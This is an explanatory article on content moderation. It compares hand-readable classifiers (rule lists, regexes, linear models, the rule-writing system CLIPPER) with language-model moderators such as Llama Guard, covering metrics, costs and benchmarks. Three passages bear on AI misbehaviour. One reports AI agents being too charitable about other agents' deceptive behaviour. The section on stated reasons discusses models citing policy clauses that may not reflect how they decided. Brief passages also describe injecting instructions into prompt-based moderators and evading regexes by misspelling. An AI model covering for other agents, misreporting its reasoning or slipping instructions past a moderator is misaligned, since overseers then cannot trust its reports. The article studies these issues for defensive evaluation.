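# Transparent classifiers written by language models for content moderation and policy enforcement

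## What transparent classifiers and language-model moderators are

Content moderation means deciding whether a text breaks the written rules of the service that hosts it. A forum or social network publishes a policy, for instance against harassment or spam, and a moderator compares each post with the policy and labels it as allowed or as breaching a particular section. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, regard this sorting by written policy as the core activity of moderation. Both had led safety or integrity teams, Willner at OpenAI and Chakrabarti at Facebook, and they describe the work as still labour-intensive, even with machine learning.

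AI assistants created a new setting for the same task, because a developer may want to check both what users ask and what the assistant answers. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "guardrail" for a layer that inspects requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and replaces whatever it blocks with a stock refusal. Checking requests stops trouble early, but checking replies gives the assistant a chance to handle a bad request well. Checking replies also raises the overall refusal rate less, according to the Meta model card reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

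A language-model moderator is a language model that reads a text, often together with the policy, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is the standard example. Such a model uses billions of numerical weights to compute its verdict, and nobody can usefully follow the calculation. A transparent classifier is one whose whole decision procedure a person can read and carry out by hand. Transparent classifiers are much older than language models, but language models can now help write them.

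### One comment, three transparent classifiers

Suppose a cooking forum forbids insults against other members, and a member writes: "You clown, this recipe needs salt."

A rule list tries if-then rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies. A short one for this forum might run:

1. If the text contains quotation marks, allow it (the writer may be reporting someone else's words).
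2. If the text contains "you" and any of the words "clown", "donkey" or "muppet", remove it.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

The comment has no quotation marks, so rule 1 does not apply. It contains "you" and "clown", so rule 2 removes it and rule 3 is not checked. The order matters because, if rules 1 and 2 were swapped, the forum would remove a member's complaint that quotes the insult. A rule set is similar to a rule list, but its rules have no order, and it adds up the weights of all the rules that match. With +1.2 for an insult word, +0.5 for "you" and a constant −1.0, the comment scores 0.7, which is above zero, so the forum removes it.

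A keyword program is short code that looks for words, phrases or regular expressions (search patterns for strings). Here is one in Python:

```
import re
def violates(text):
    pattern = r"\byou( are)?( an?)? (clown|donkey|muppet)\b"
    return bool(re.search(pattern, text.lower()))
```

The program converts the comment to lower case and searches for "you", then optionally "are", then optionally "a" or "an", then one of the three nouns. It finds "you clown" and returns true.

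A linear model adds up the weights of a text's features, which here are its words, and compares the total with a threshold. If "clown" has a weight of +1.5, "you" +0.4, "salt" −0.2, "recipe" −0.6 and every other word zero, the comment scores 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, just enough for removal at a threshold of 1.0.

All three classifiers are crude. The rule list and the linear model, which gives a score of 1.3, both remove the innocent post "We hired a clown for the party. Have you got a cake recipe?" The keyword program correctly leaves it alone because "you" and "clown" are not next to each other, but it misses "you're a clown" because its pattern requires a space after "you". Because the classifiers are so simple, a person can point to the line or weight that caused each mistake and work out what else a repair would change. Repairs of this sort cannot make the program account for whether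 the two members are old friends.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) further trained Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion weights, on examples that Meta's in-house specialists had labelled. Each example is a single block of text in four parts. The first part tells the model whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with plain descriptions of what each includes and excludes. The third is the conversation, and the fourth describes the required output. The original policy had six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard 4 keeps this layout and comes with fourteen categories, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers can replace them with their own descriptions.

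The verdict can depend on whether the model is instructed to judge the user or the assistant. In the team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model should classify the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, under criminal planning.

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. The first token of Llama Guard's output is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" there works as a score between 0 and 1. On the page for the third version, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta describes reading the score this way and applying a threshold. If "unsafe" gets 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 flags the text and a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. When the verdict is unsafe, a second line lists the categories, but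 a developer who wants a separate score for each can run the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt.

Llama Guard's developers trained it to use the policy in its prompt rather than rely only on what it had absorbed in training. They deleted categories at random from some training examples. In others, they deleted exactly the categories that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". The evidence that this worked is positive but limited. On a test set that OpenAI had built around its own policy, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its native categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Adding a few examples per category raised the score to 0.872. Small gains like these are consistent with a model that reads the policy when the two policies largely overlap, but also with one that relies mostly on its training.

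The language-model moderator in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) learned its policy in training and reads no policy at run time. It returns fourteen category scores and generates no text. Many organisations instead paste their policy document into the prompt of a general-purpose model, a practice that Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, call standard. When the text being judged is in the same prompt as the instructions, its author can try to add instructions of their own, and Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may be susceptible to this. A regular expression has no instructions to override, but an author can evade it more easily, by misspelling a word it matches, such as "clown".

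### Where the language model sits

People call several quite different systems transparent or interpretable. A useful way to distinguish them is by whether they use the language model at build time, when somebody makes the classifier, or at run time, when the classifier judges each new text.

Some systems use a language model only to build the classifier. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, repeatedly show a model a sample of labelled examples and ask it for one more rule, which may be a test for certain words or a regular expression. The finished classifier is a small set of weighted rules that runs as ordinary code, without a language model. They also mention researchers who, while investigating a hacking incident, worked with AI agents to design simple regular expressions for sorting messages. The agents could have sorted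 the messages directly, but the same investigation had found them too charitable in describing other agents' deceptive behaviour. This design meets the strict definition of a transparent classifier. Its weakness is that it can classify a new text only by the words and patterns already in its rules.

A different approach keeps the logic readable but has a neural network supply the inputs at run time. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) turns the German criminal provision on incitement to hatred into a tree of yes-or-no questions joined by AND and OR. An offence requires an attacking action AND a protected target AND suitability to disturb the public peace. The attacking action can be either incitement to hatred OR a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A language model answers the questions at the ends of the branches, and fixed logic combines the answers.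 In one example, a post calls for the extermination of "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. The post calls for violence against a protected target, but in von Cossel's analysis it is not suited to disturb the public peace, because the target is the country's majority. Since all three conditions must hold, the post is not an offence. Anybody can see which answer decided the case, but not why the language model gave it, which is as obscure as a verdict from Llama Guard.

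The concept bottleneck is a variant of this approach in which a network scores named concepts and a simple, readable model classifies content using only those scores. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to hate speech and counter-speech. Its concepts are adjectives, and a language model scores how well each one fits a comment.

Other systems have rules in readable prose and use a language model to apply them at run time. Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, leaves the official policy as it is and adds a "playbook" of ordered clauses. Within each section of the policy, exceptions come before violations, and every clause includes a note on when not to apply it. The model returns a short rationale, the identifiers of the clauses it applied, and a decision. In 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti had recommended a similar structure for policy prompts, with categories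 ordered so that a text caught by one never reaches the next. This is the structure of a rule list, but LEDGER's clauses depend on matters such as the speaker's intent, which a string search cannot determine. The same model also generates the cited identifiers, so they are weaker evidence of how the decision came about than a line of code that demonstrably ran.

These designs differ in how reliably a person can predict the machine's verdict from the rules and the comment about the clown. With rules about words, a careful person can always predict it. With a question tree, they also need the network's answers to questions such as "Is this an insult?" and "Is the target a member?" With prose clauses, they predict it correctly only if they and the model happen to read both the clause and the comment the same way.

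### Precision, recall and the share of violations

Recall is the share of violations that a moderator flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. For example, a moderator with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate might receive 100,000 texts of which half are violations, or 100,000 texts of which 1% are.

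| | Half are violations | 1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Hits | 40,000 | 800 |
| Missed violations | 10,000 | 200 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 98% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The moderator is the same in both columns. Only the mix of texts has changed, and F1 has dropped by half. With p for the share of violations,

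$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{recall}}{p \times \text{recall} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

and when p is small, the harmless texts are so numerous that even 2% of them swamp the hits. To get back to 98% precision in the right-hand column, the moderator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, a hundredth of what it has.

The other rows hide the problem to varying degrees. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, goes up, but a moderator that never flagged anything would score higher still, at 99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this problem in general form. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores computed separately for each class, as *Case as Judge* (2026) explains for moderation, so a high score on the easier "harmless" class can offset a low score on violations. AUC is the chance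 that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the proportion of violations, so it is good for comparing how well moderators rank texts but useless for predicting how many false alarms reviewers will receive.

AUC also requires scores. The table's 0.89 was calculated as if the moderator gave only verdicts, and many commercial moderators give little more. *Poly-Guard* (2025) left out score-based measures because several of the services it tested expose no score. Where scores exist, a team can choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set limit and see how many violations the model still catches. Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag 5% of safe texts and found that models with nearly the same F1 can catch very different shares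 of violations.

Violations are often rare in practice, according to Manickavasagam (2026), who measures the share of views that go to violating content in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. *TWGuard* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 7.2% for its real-world data from Taiwan. Test sets often contain a much larger share of violations. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled for Llama Guard, 48% were violations, and Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, deliberately balanced their data from 97 Reddit communities. A random sample of posts would yield few violations to learn from or to measure recall on. But on a balanced test, a moderator that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. In a more extreme case, 97% of the texts in a Polish benchmark concern crime. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski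 (2026), in *Baszta*, calculate that labelling every input as crime, and as nothing else, scores 0.910 on it in micro F1, which pools the counts of all categories.

Llama Guard 3 was much less precise on real traffic than on Meta's in-house English test. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested several moderators on 3,000 unfiltered prompts from Polish users. Llama Guard 3 flagged 323 of them, and human annotators applying its own categories agreed with about 44 of those flags, a precision of 14%. On Meta's test, the same model had 95% precision, 93% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, which implies that about 43% of the test texts were violations. If only 1.5% were violations and the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 26%, so the rarity of violations alone would explain most of the gap. The rest looks like distribution shift, a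 difference between the texts a classifier was built on and the texts it meets in use. Llama Guard 3 does not support Polish, and the English test used assistants' replies while the Polish one used users' prompts.

Balanced tests inflate some moderators' scores more than others, so they can rank moderators in the wrong order. For example, an imaginary keyword program that catches only half of all violations but wrongly flags just one harmless text in a thousand would have an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, well below the 0.88 of the moderator in the table. When 1% of texts are violations, the keyword program would score higher, with 0.63 against 0.42.

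## What current language-model moderators achieve and cost

Most published comparisons of language-model moderators use prompts to AI assistants rather than forum posts. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested their own model of that name and six others on the same datasets. The table below covers four of those datasets. OpenAI Moderation follows OpenAI's content policy, and Inan and colleagues had used it to test the first Llama Guard. Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, covers a broad range of harms and includes short fragments of longer conversations. HarmBench is a red-teaming dataset, whose prompts are designed to elicit harmful replies from an assistant. WildGuardTest mixes harmful and harmless prompts.

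The scores are F1 in per cent. The team timed three of the moderators on texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens, using one data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

| Moderator | Weights | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 73.5 | 70.6 | 97.2 | 73.0 | – |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 7 billion | 72.1 | 80.7 | 98.9 | 88.9 | – |
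| ShieldGemma (Google) | 27 billion | 80.5 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 85–314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 68.8 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 423–486 ms |
| GLiGuard (Fastino Labs) | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 26–73 ms |

Size is a poor guide to accuracy among these five models. ShieldGemma, the largest, comes first on OpenAI Moderation but last on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. GLiGuard has one-ninetieth as many weights as ShieldGemma and scores within two points of the leader on three of the four test sets. GLiGuard is fast because it reads the category names and the text together and scores every category in a single pass, whereas Llama Guard and its relatives generate their verdicts token by token. Some of GLiGuard's success on WildGuardTest may come from having been trained on the companion training set.

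HarmBench mainly tests whether a moderator flags enough. Zaratiana and colleagues made GLiGuard flag every prompt it assigned to any harm category, even if its overall verdict was "safe". Its HarmBench score rose from 95.8 to 99.0, while its OpenAI Moderation score fell from 73.0 to 69.0.

GLiGuard also makes mistakes that people usually associate with word lists. It flagged "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about charging for a newsletter as a non-violent crime. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Some apparent errors, though, are the annotators' mistakes. Annotators labeled "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" safe in one set and "Are you doing well today?" unsafe in another. Because of such labels, 100 is not a realistic score for a transparent classifier on these sets, and one that came close would probably have learned some of the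 annotators' mistakes.

### Random posts from a social network

Moderating ordinary posts is a harder test and much closer to what a platform has to do. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them to be violations. They then gave several models each post, including any images, along with Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words.

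| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The sample has only about 27 violations, so one post changes recall by almost four points. The order of neighbouring rows therefore means little, though large gaps are more reliable. Nearly half of even the best model's flags were wrong. Bluesky's own system, which combines an automated service called Hive with human moderators, raised no false alarms but caught only about three violations.

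A keyword program that seldom flags a post, but is right when it does, would resemble Bluesky's current system, so the standard for a replacement is lower than the benchmark scores suggest. However, six of Bluesky's nine main labels cover sexual, graphic or self-harm material, much of which is presumably in images, where a keyword program can find nothing. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled but that closely resembled labelled ones, the team judged 35% to be violations. The four general-purpose language models that they compared with Bluesky's system caught 84% to 88% of these missed violations, with a precision of 72% to 80%.

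Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model from which Meta made it. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt improved Llama Guard's results, but not enough to match Llama 4. Meta built Llama Guard for conversations with assistants, not social-media posts. The same mismatch affects the later comparison of word scores with Llama Guard 2 on Reddit removals.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared written instructions with examples. When the models had only short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding each label's detailed scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The team then replaced these details with past decisions on ten typical posts per label. Gemini 3.5 did about as well (F1 0.59), at roughly three times the cost. Gemma 4's recall rose to 0.92, but its precision fell to 0.31. Using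 the past posts most similar to the one under review worked worst, because the models then flagged too much, often as "rude". These results are encouraging for moderation by explicit rules, which on these posts worked at least as well as past decisions and cost less to apply.

### Moderators that read any policy

To build a model with no fixed policy of its own, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a model with nine billion weights on texts that each appear several times, with a different policy each time and often a different correct answer. On the cooking forum, for example, "You clown, this recipe needs salt" might appear once with a ban on all insults, where the answer is 1, and once with a ban on threats only, where the answer is 0. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get one of the two wrong.

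The method works only if each policy clearly determines the verdict for every text, so the team had a language model reword each draft policy and ran an automated labelling tool with both versions. They studied the texts that received different verdicts and revised the draft until the two sets of verdicts agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also left out any criterion that depends on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. Policies this explicit would be the easiest to turn into fixed rules, although their conditions still concern meanings rather than particular words.

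CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on its makers' own hate-speech test, against 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. The test used policies and texts that were absent from CoPE's training data. On ETHOS, an outside hate-speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%. The first result may partly reflect how well CoPE fits its makers' style of policy. CoPE's weakest area was harassment, at 73%.

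CoPE outputs a single token, 0 or 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes the policy as input but writes out a chain of reasoning before it classifies, which takes longer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a moderator that lets developers turn reasoning off for speed, or on for complex or unfamiliar policies.

PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, is much smaller. It reads a policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories in one pass, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak's *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (2026), a launch post that Musubi helped to publish. Сизов's *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports a response time under 50 milliseconds and says that changing the policy requires no retraining. An earlier version let developers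 enter their own category names and short rules, according to *PolicyLM-1B*, a page from the hosting company Baseten.

### Decision models and hate speech

PolicyLM is a decision model, a type that became popular after TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. A decision model takes a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of composing a reply. Some are new networks, but an ordinary language model can do the same job. A program labels the permitted answers A and B and reads the probability the model gives each letter, much as developers read the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard.

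Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested six decision-model set-ups on hate speech, a central category in most moderation policies. Of their four datasets, MHS contains real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains real posts from Twitter and Gab. For Dynamic, annotators wrote texts to fool classifiers. HateCheck contains constructed cases that test particular skills, such as telling an attack from a reply that condemns it. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models when the prompt included each dataset's own definition of hate speech, and the time and price per text on HateCheck.

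| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Median time | Price per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 | 1,426 ms | $1,177 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 | 844 ms | $120 |
| Jev | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 336 ms | $33 |
| CoPE | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.936 | 266 ms | own hardware |
| Decider | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 134 ms | own hardware |
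| Laya | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 48 ms | own hardware |

GPT-6 Sol scores 1.6 points higher than Jev on HateCheck and costs 36 times as much. The small model Decider beat both of OpenAI's models by at least 11 points on the real comments in MHS, but it was among the weakest on Dynamic. A platform cannot tell from these scores which model would suit its own posts.

The study also included a linear model based on the frequencies of words and short runs of characters. On the harder task of sorting HateXplain posts into hateful, merely offensive and normal, it scored 0.639, ahead of GPT-6 Sol's 0.604. The linear model was trained on 5,000 posts labeled by the same annotators as the test posts, while GPT-6 Sol was given only a definition. So a linear model can match a leading language model when labels from the same source are available. This advantage disappears on data from other sources,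 as classifiers trained on one dataset lost up to 54 points on another.

Supplying the definition did not consistently improve agreement with the annotators. Paschalides and colleagues ran seven models with and without it on the four datasets. Of the 28 comparisons, agreement clearly improved in eight, clearly worsened in eight, and showed no clear change in the other 12. Even CoPE, which is designed to follow the policy it receives, lost agreement on three of the four datasets. This seems to conflict with the Bluesky result, where more policy detail helped. A likely reason is that Majumdar and colleagues labelled their posts under Bluesky's own labels, whereas annotators of hate-speech datasets may not have followed the published definition closely. In that case, a model could apply the definition correctly and still disagree with the annotators.

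### What is left of the keyword program's advantages

At the prices in the table, a platform that receives 100 million short posts a day would pay about $3,300 a day to check them with Jev, $12,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $118,000 with GPT-6 Sol. A platform with a long policy would pay more, because providers charge by the amount of text and the hate-speech definitions in this test were short. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49, or $6.50 to $12 per thousand posts, to have Gemini 3.5 label the 4,000 Bluesky posts, many of which had images.

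A platform could also run its own moderator. GLiGuard handled up to 253 texts a second on one GPU, or about 22 million a day, so five GPUs would cover the whole platform. Qwen3Guard, at 19 texts a second, would need about 60, although software designed for heavy traffic would reduce that number. A keyword program with a modest list of patterns would need perhaps a few hours of ordinary processor time, costing less than a dollar. That is thousands of times cheaper than Jev, but $3,300 a day is unlikely to determine which moderator a company of that size chooses. The difference might matter more for a volunteer forum without a GPU, or for a filter that has to run on a phone.

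Platforms can also combine cheap and expensive models. Paschalides and colleagues kept Laya's verdicts on most of Dynamic but used GPT-6 Sol for the 20% of texts on which Laya was least certain. This raised macro-F1 from 0.658 to 0.729, at about a fifth of the price of using GPT-6 Sol alone. A keyword program could replace Laya only if it also indicated which of its verdicts were doubtful.

Speed matters most when a platform checks a message before anyone sees it. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the limit for such filtering at about 100 milliseconds. CoPE is advertised as taking under 200 milliseconds, so it may not meet that limit. GLiGuard and Laya typically meet it on short texts, and PolicyLM's maker says that it does too. A regular expression takes only microseconds, but a person in a chat would not notice the difference between that and a model that meets the limit.

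The two approaches are more evenly matched on ease of change. With a policy-reading model, a moderator rewrites a sentence and the new rule takes effect at once, even if it concerns an idea that no list of words could capture. But the effect of the edit is hard to predict. In the hate-speech test, adding a definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, and for one model on Dynamic it corrected the verdicts on 7% of the texts and introduced errors on 14%. If the cooking forum adds "turnip" to its regular expression, the only new removals are comments that call somebody a turnip, and a moderator can list them all by searching past posts. The moderator could also rerun a language model on past posts, but that would show the effect only on those posts and would not explain why a verdict changed.

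### Reclaimed slurs

Communities sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at them, using it as a term of pride or friendship. A keyword program cannot distinguish reclaimed uses from hostile ones by the slur alone, so language models should be clearly better here. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

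The models' agreement with the community was close to chance. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and they did worst on the n-word. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better than labeling every post as reclaimed, and only when the prompt included explicit definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, as a search for the slur would.

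The comparison disadvantages some of the moderators. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 cannot answer a question about reclaimed language, so Chance and Chang counted any flag as a verdict of "derogatory". WildGuard's developers had also designed it for requests to assistants. The models are older than those in the Bluesky test. Even so, a platform that used them would have removed many posts by the people its hate-speech policy is meant to protect. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that its new research includes the effect of moderation on free expression.

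Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and harmed others. ShieldGemma's F1 rose the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the line lowered the scores ShieldGemma gave to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling them apart.

### What a stated reason reveals

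Many language-model moderators can give a reason for a verdict or quote the clause they applied. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the verdict. Llama Guard writes "unsafe" before it names a category, so the named category cannot have been a written step towards the verdict. When a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning first, that text can influence the verdict. NVIDIA found that reasoning improves results on unfamiliar policies, which suggests that the text sometimes does influence the verdict, but not that every reason in it played a part.

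Chance and Chang found signs that models' justifications follow the wording of the prompt. Once the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use, the justifications used many words from those definitions, regardless of the verdict. "Reclamatory", previously not among the leading terms, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post with the n-word was derogatory. Most of the vocabulary that had distinguished justifications about one slur from those about another disappeared.

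Quoted clauses are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to support their verdicts with excerpts from Bluesky's policy, which they had divided into 177 rules. Gemma 4 never cited half of the rules. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. The clauses may have led the models to their verdicts, or the models may have reached their verdicts some other way and then picked clauses to fit. Deleting the cited clause and running the model again would help to distinguish these explanations. The team's comparison of longer and shorter policies is a rough version of this test, and 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same. For most posts, then, the models did not need the detailed clauses to reach their verdicts, even where they might quote one. The clause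 identifiers in LEDGER need the same test.

Another approach is to check whether a model is consistent about its reasons. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models whether a text was toxic and why, and then questioned them about their answers. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, said in over 90% of cases that its full list of reasons was sufficient. When the researchers presented the reasons for a "toxic" verdict one at a time, it usually said that a single one was not enough, and it scored between 0.06 and 0.14 out of 1 on their measure. They regard this as inconsistent, because one violation makes a text toxic. That standard is debatable, since several weak signs can add up to a violation, as they do in a linear model. The smaller models' failures are harder to excuse, since one often said that its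 reasons were sufficient and then added more, and two frequently ignored the question. These models are now old, and consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a model could give the same false explanation every time.

Paschalides and colleagues tried to guarantee that part of the explanation matches how the decision was made. The model answers separate questions, such as whether a text targets people for an innate characteristic and whether it is abusive, and a fixed rule combines the answers, as in von Cossel's question tree. The record therefore shows which answer decided the case. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this method clearly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The largest gain was on MHS, where a small model had labelled nearly every comment as hate. Using the questions removed 1,255 of its false alarms, and in 96% of those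 the model had answered that the comment was abusive but did not target anyone's identity.

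## Rule sets that a language model writes one rule at a time

Asking a language model separate questions about a comment makes the last step of classification readable, but the model still has to process every comment. CLIPPER, the rule-writing system that Kumar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, avoids this by using a language model only to build the classifier.

CLIPPER adapts SLIPPER, a program that William Cohen, one of CLIPPER's developers, published with Yoram Singer in 1999. Both use boosting, which builds a classifier out of many weak parts, one at a time. After each addition, the program gives more weight to the training examples the classifier still gets wrong, so the next part deals mainly with those. In SLIPPER, each part is a rule such as "the text contains *free* and *prize*", and a search procedure assembles the rule one condition at a time. CLIPPER has a language model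 write each rule instead.

### One round, step by step

CLIPPER works in rounds, starting from n labelled texts that each have a weight. The weights are equal at first and always sum to 1.

1. The program draws a random sample of up to 100 texts, favouring the heavier ones.
2. It shows the sample, with labels and weights, to the language model and asks for one rule. The rule should be a short Python function that returns true for a large group of texts, most of them violations. The prompt tells the model to leave everything else to later rounds.
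3. It runs the function on all n training texts and adds up the weight of the violations that the rule covers (p) and of the harmless texts that it covers (q).
4. It accepts the rule if p is large enough compared with q. Otherwise it drops the rule and adjusts the default score, which every text receives.
5. It recalculates the weights of the texts and draws a fresh sample.

The program settles the number of rounds beforehand by testing how many SLIPPER needs on the same data, since running SLIPPER requires no paid calls to a model. An accepted rule gets the weight

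$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\varepsilon}{q+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{2n}$$

where the small constant ε keeps the weight finite when a rule covers no harmless text at all. With y = +1 for a violation and −1 for a harmless text, the program then multiplies the weight of every text that the rule covers by $e^{-y\alpha}$ and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The finished classifier adds the default score b to the weights of the matching rules,

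$$F(x) = b + \sum_{\text{rules that match } x} \alpha$$

and flags the text if the total is above zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the moderators of the cooking forum have labelled 1,000 comments, 300 of them as insults. The default score comes from the same formula, applied to all the comments at once: ½ ln(0.30/0.70), or about −0.42. Because this score is negative, a comment that matches no rule stays up. The program also uses the default score to reweight the comments, so that the insults and the harmless comments each have a total weight of 0.5.

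The language model now sees its sample and returns, say, this rule:

```
def covers(x):
    text = x["text"].lower()
    insult = re.search(r"\b(clown|donkey|muppet)s?\b", text)
    return bool(insult) and '"' not in text
```

On the full training set, the rule matches 120 of the 300 insults and 28 harmless comments about hired clowns, donkey rides and *The Muppet Show*. With the current weights, these matches give p = 0.20 and q = 0.02. Leaving out ε, which is 0.0005 here, the rule's weight is ½ ln(10), or about +1.15. A comment that matches this rule alone scores 1.15 − 0.42 = 0.73, so the forum removes it.

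Reweighting then changes what the language model will see next.

| Comments | Number | Total weight before | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults that the rule covers | 120 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Insults that it misses | 180 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Harmless comments that it covers | 28 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Other harmless comments | 672 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

An innocent comment about a hired clown now weighs more than four times as much as an insult that the rule has already caught, so the next sample will probably include several such comments. The insults and the harmless comments that the rule covers now have the same total weight. The formula for α is designed to balance them this way, so if the model proposed the same rule again, p would equal q and the rule would get a weight of zero.

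In step 4, CLIPPER accepts a rule only if √p − √q is greater than the difference between √P and √Q, where P and Q are the total weights of all violations and all harmless texts. After reweighting but before rescaling, the weights sum to 1 − (√p − √q)², which is 0.91 for the clown rule. The product of these sums over all rounds is an upper limit on the share of training texts that the finished classifier gets wrong, so a smaller sum is better. Adjusting the default score also reduces the sum, so a new rule must reduce it more to be accepted.

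In the second round, P is 0.40 and Q is 0.60, so the difference between the square roots of a rule's p and q must exceed 0.14. Suppose the model proposes a rule that matches 27 of the missed insults but also 25 harmless comments. Its p is about 0.05 and its q about 0.02, so the difference is 0.08 and CLIPPER rejects the rule. It lowers the default from −0.42 to −0.62 instead, which the clown rule still outweighs.

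Accepted rules always have positive weights, so no rule can count in favor of keeping a text. The forum's exception for quotations cannot be a separate rule, as it was in the rule list. It has to be written into each rule that needs it, like the check for quotation marks in the code.

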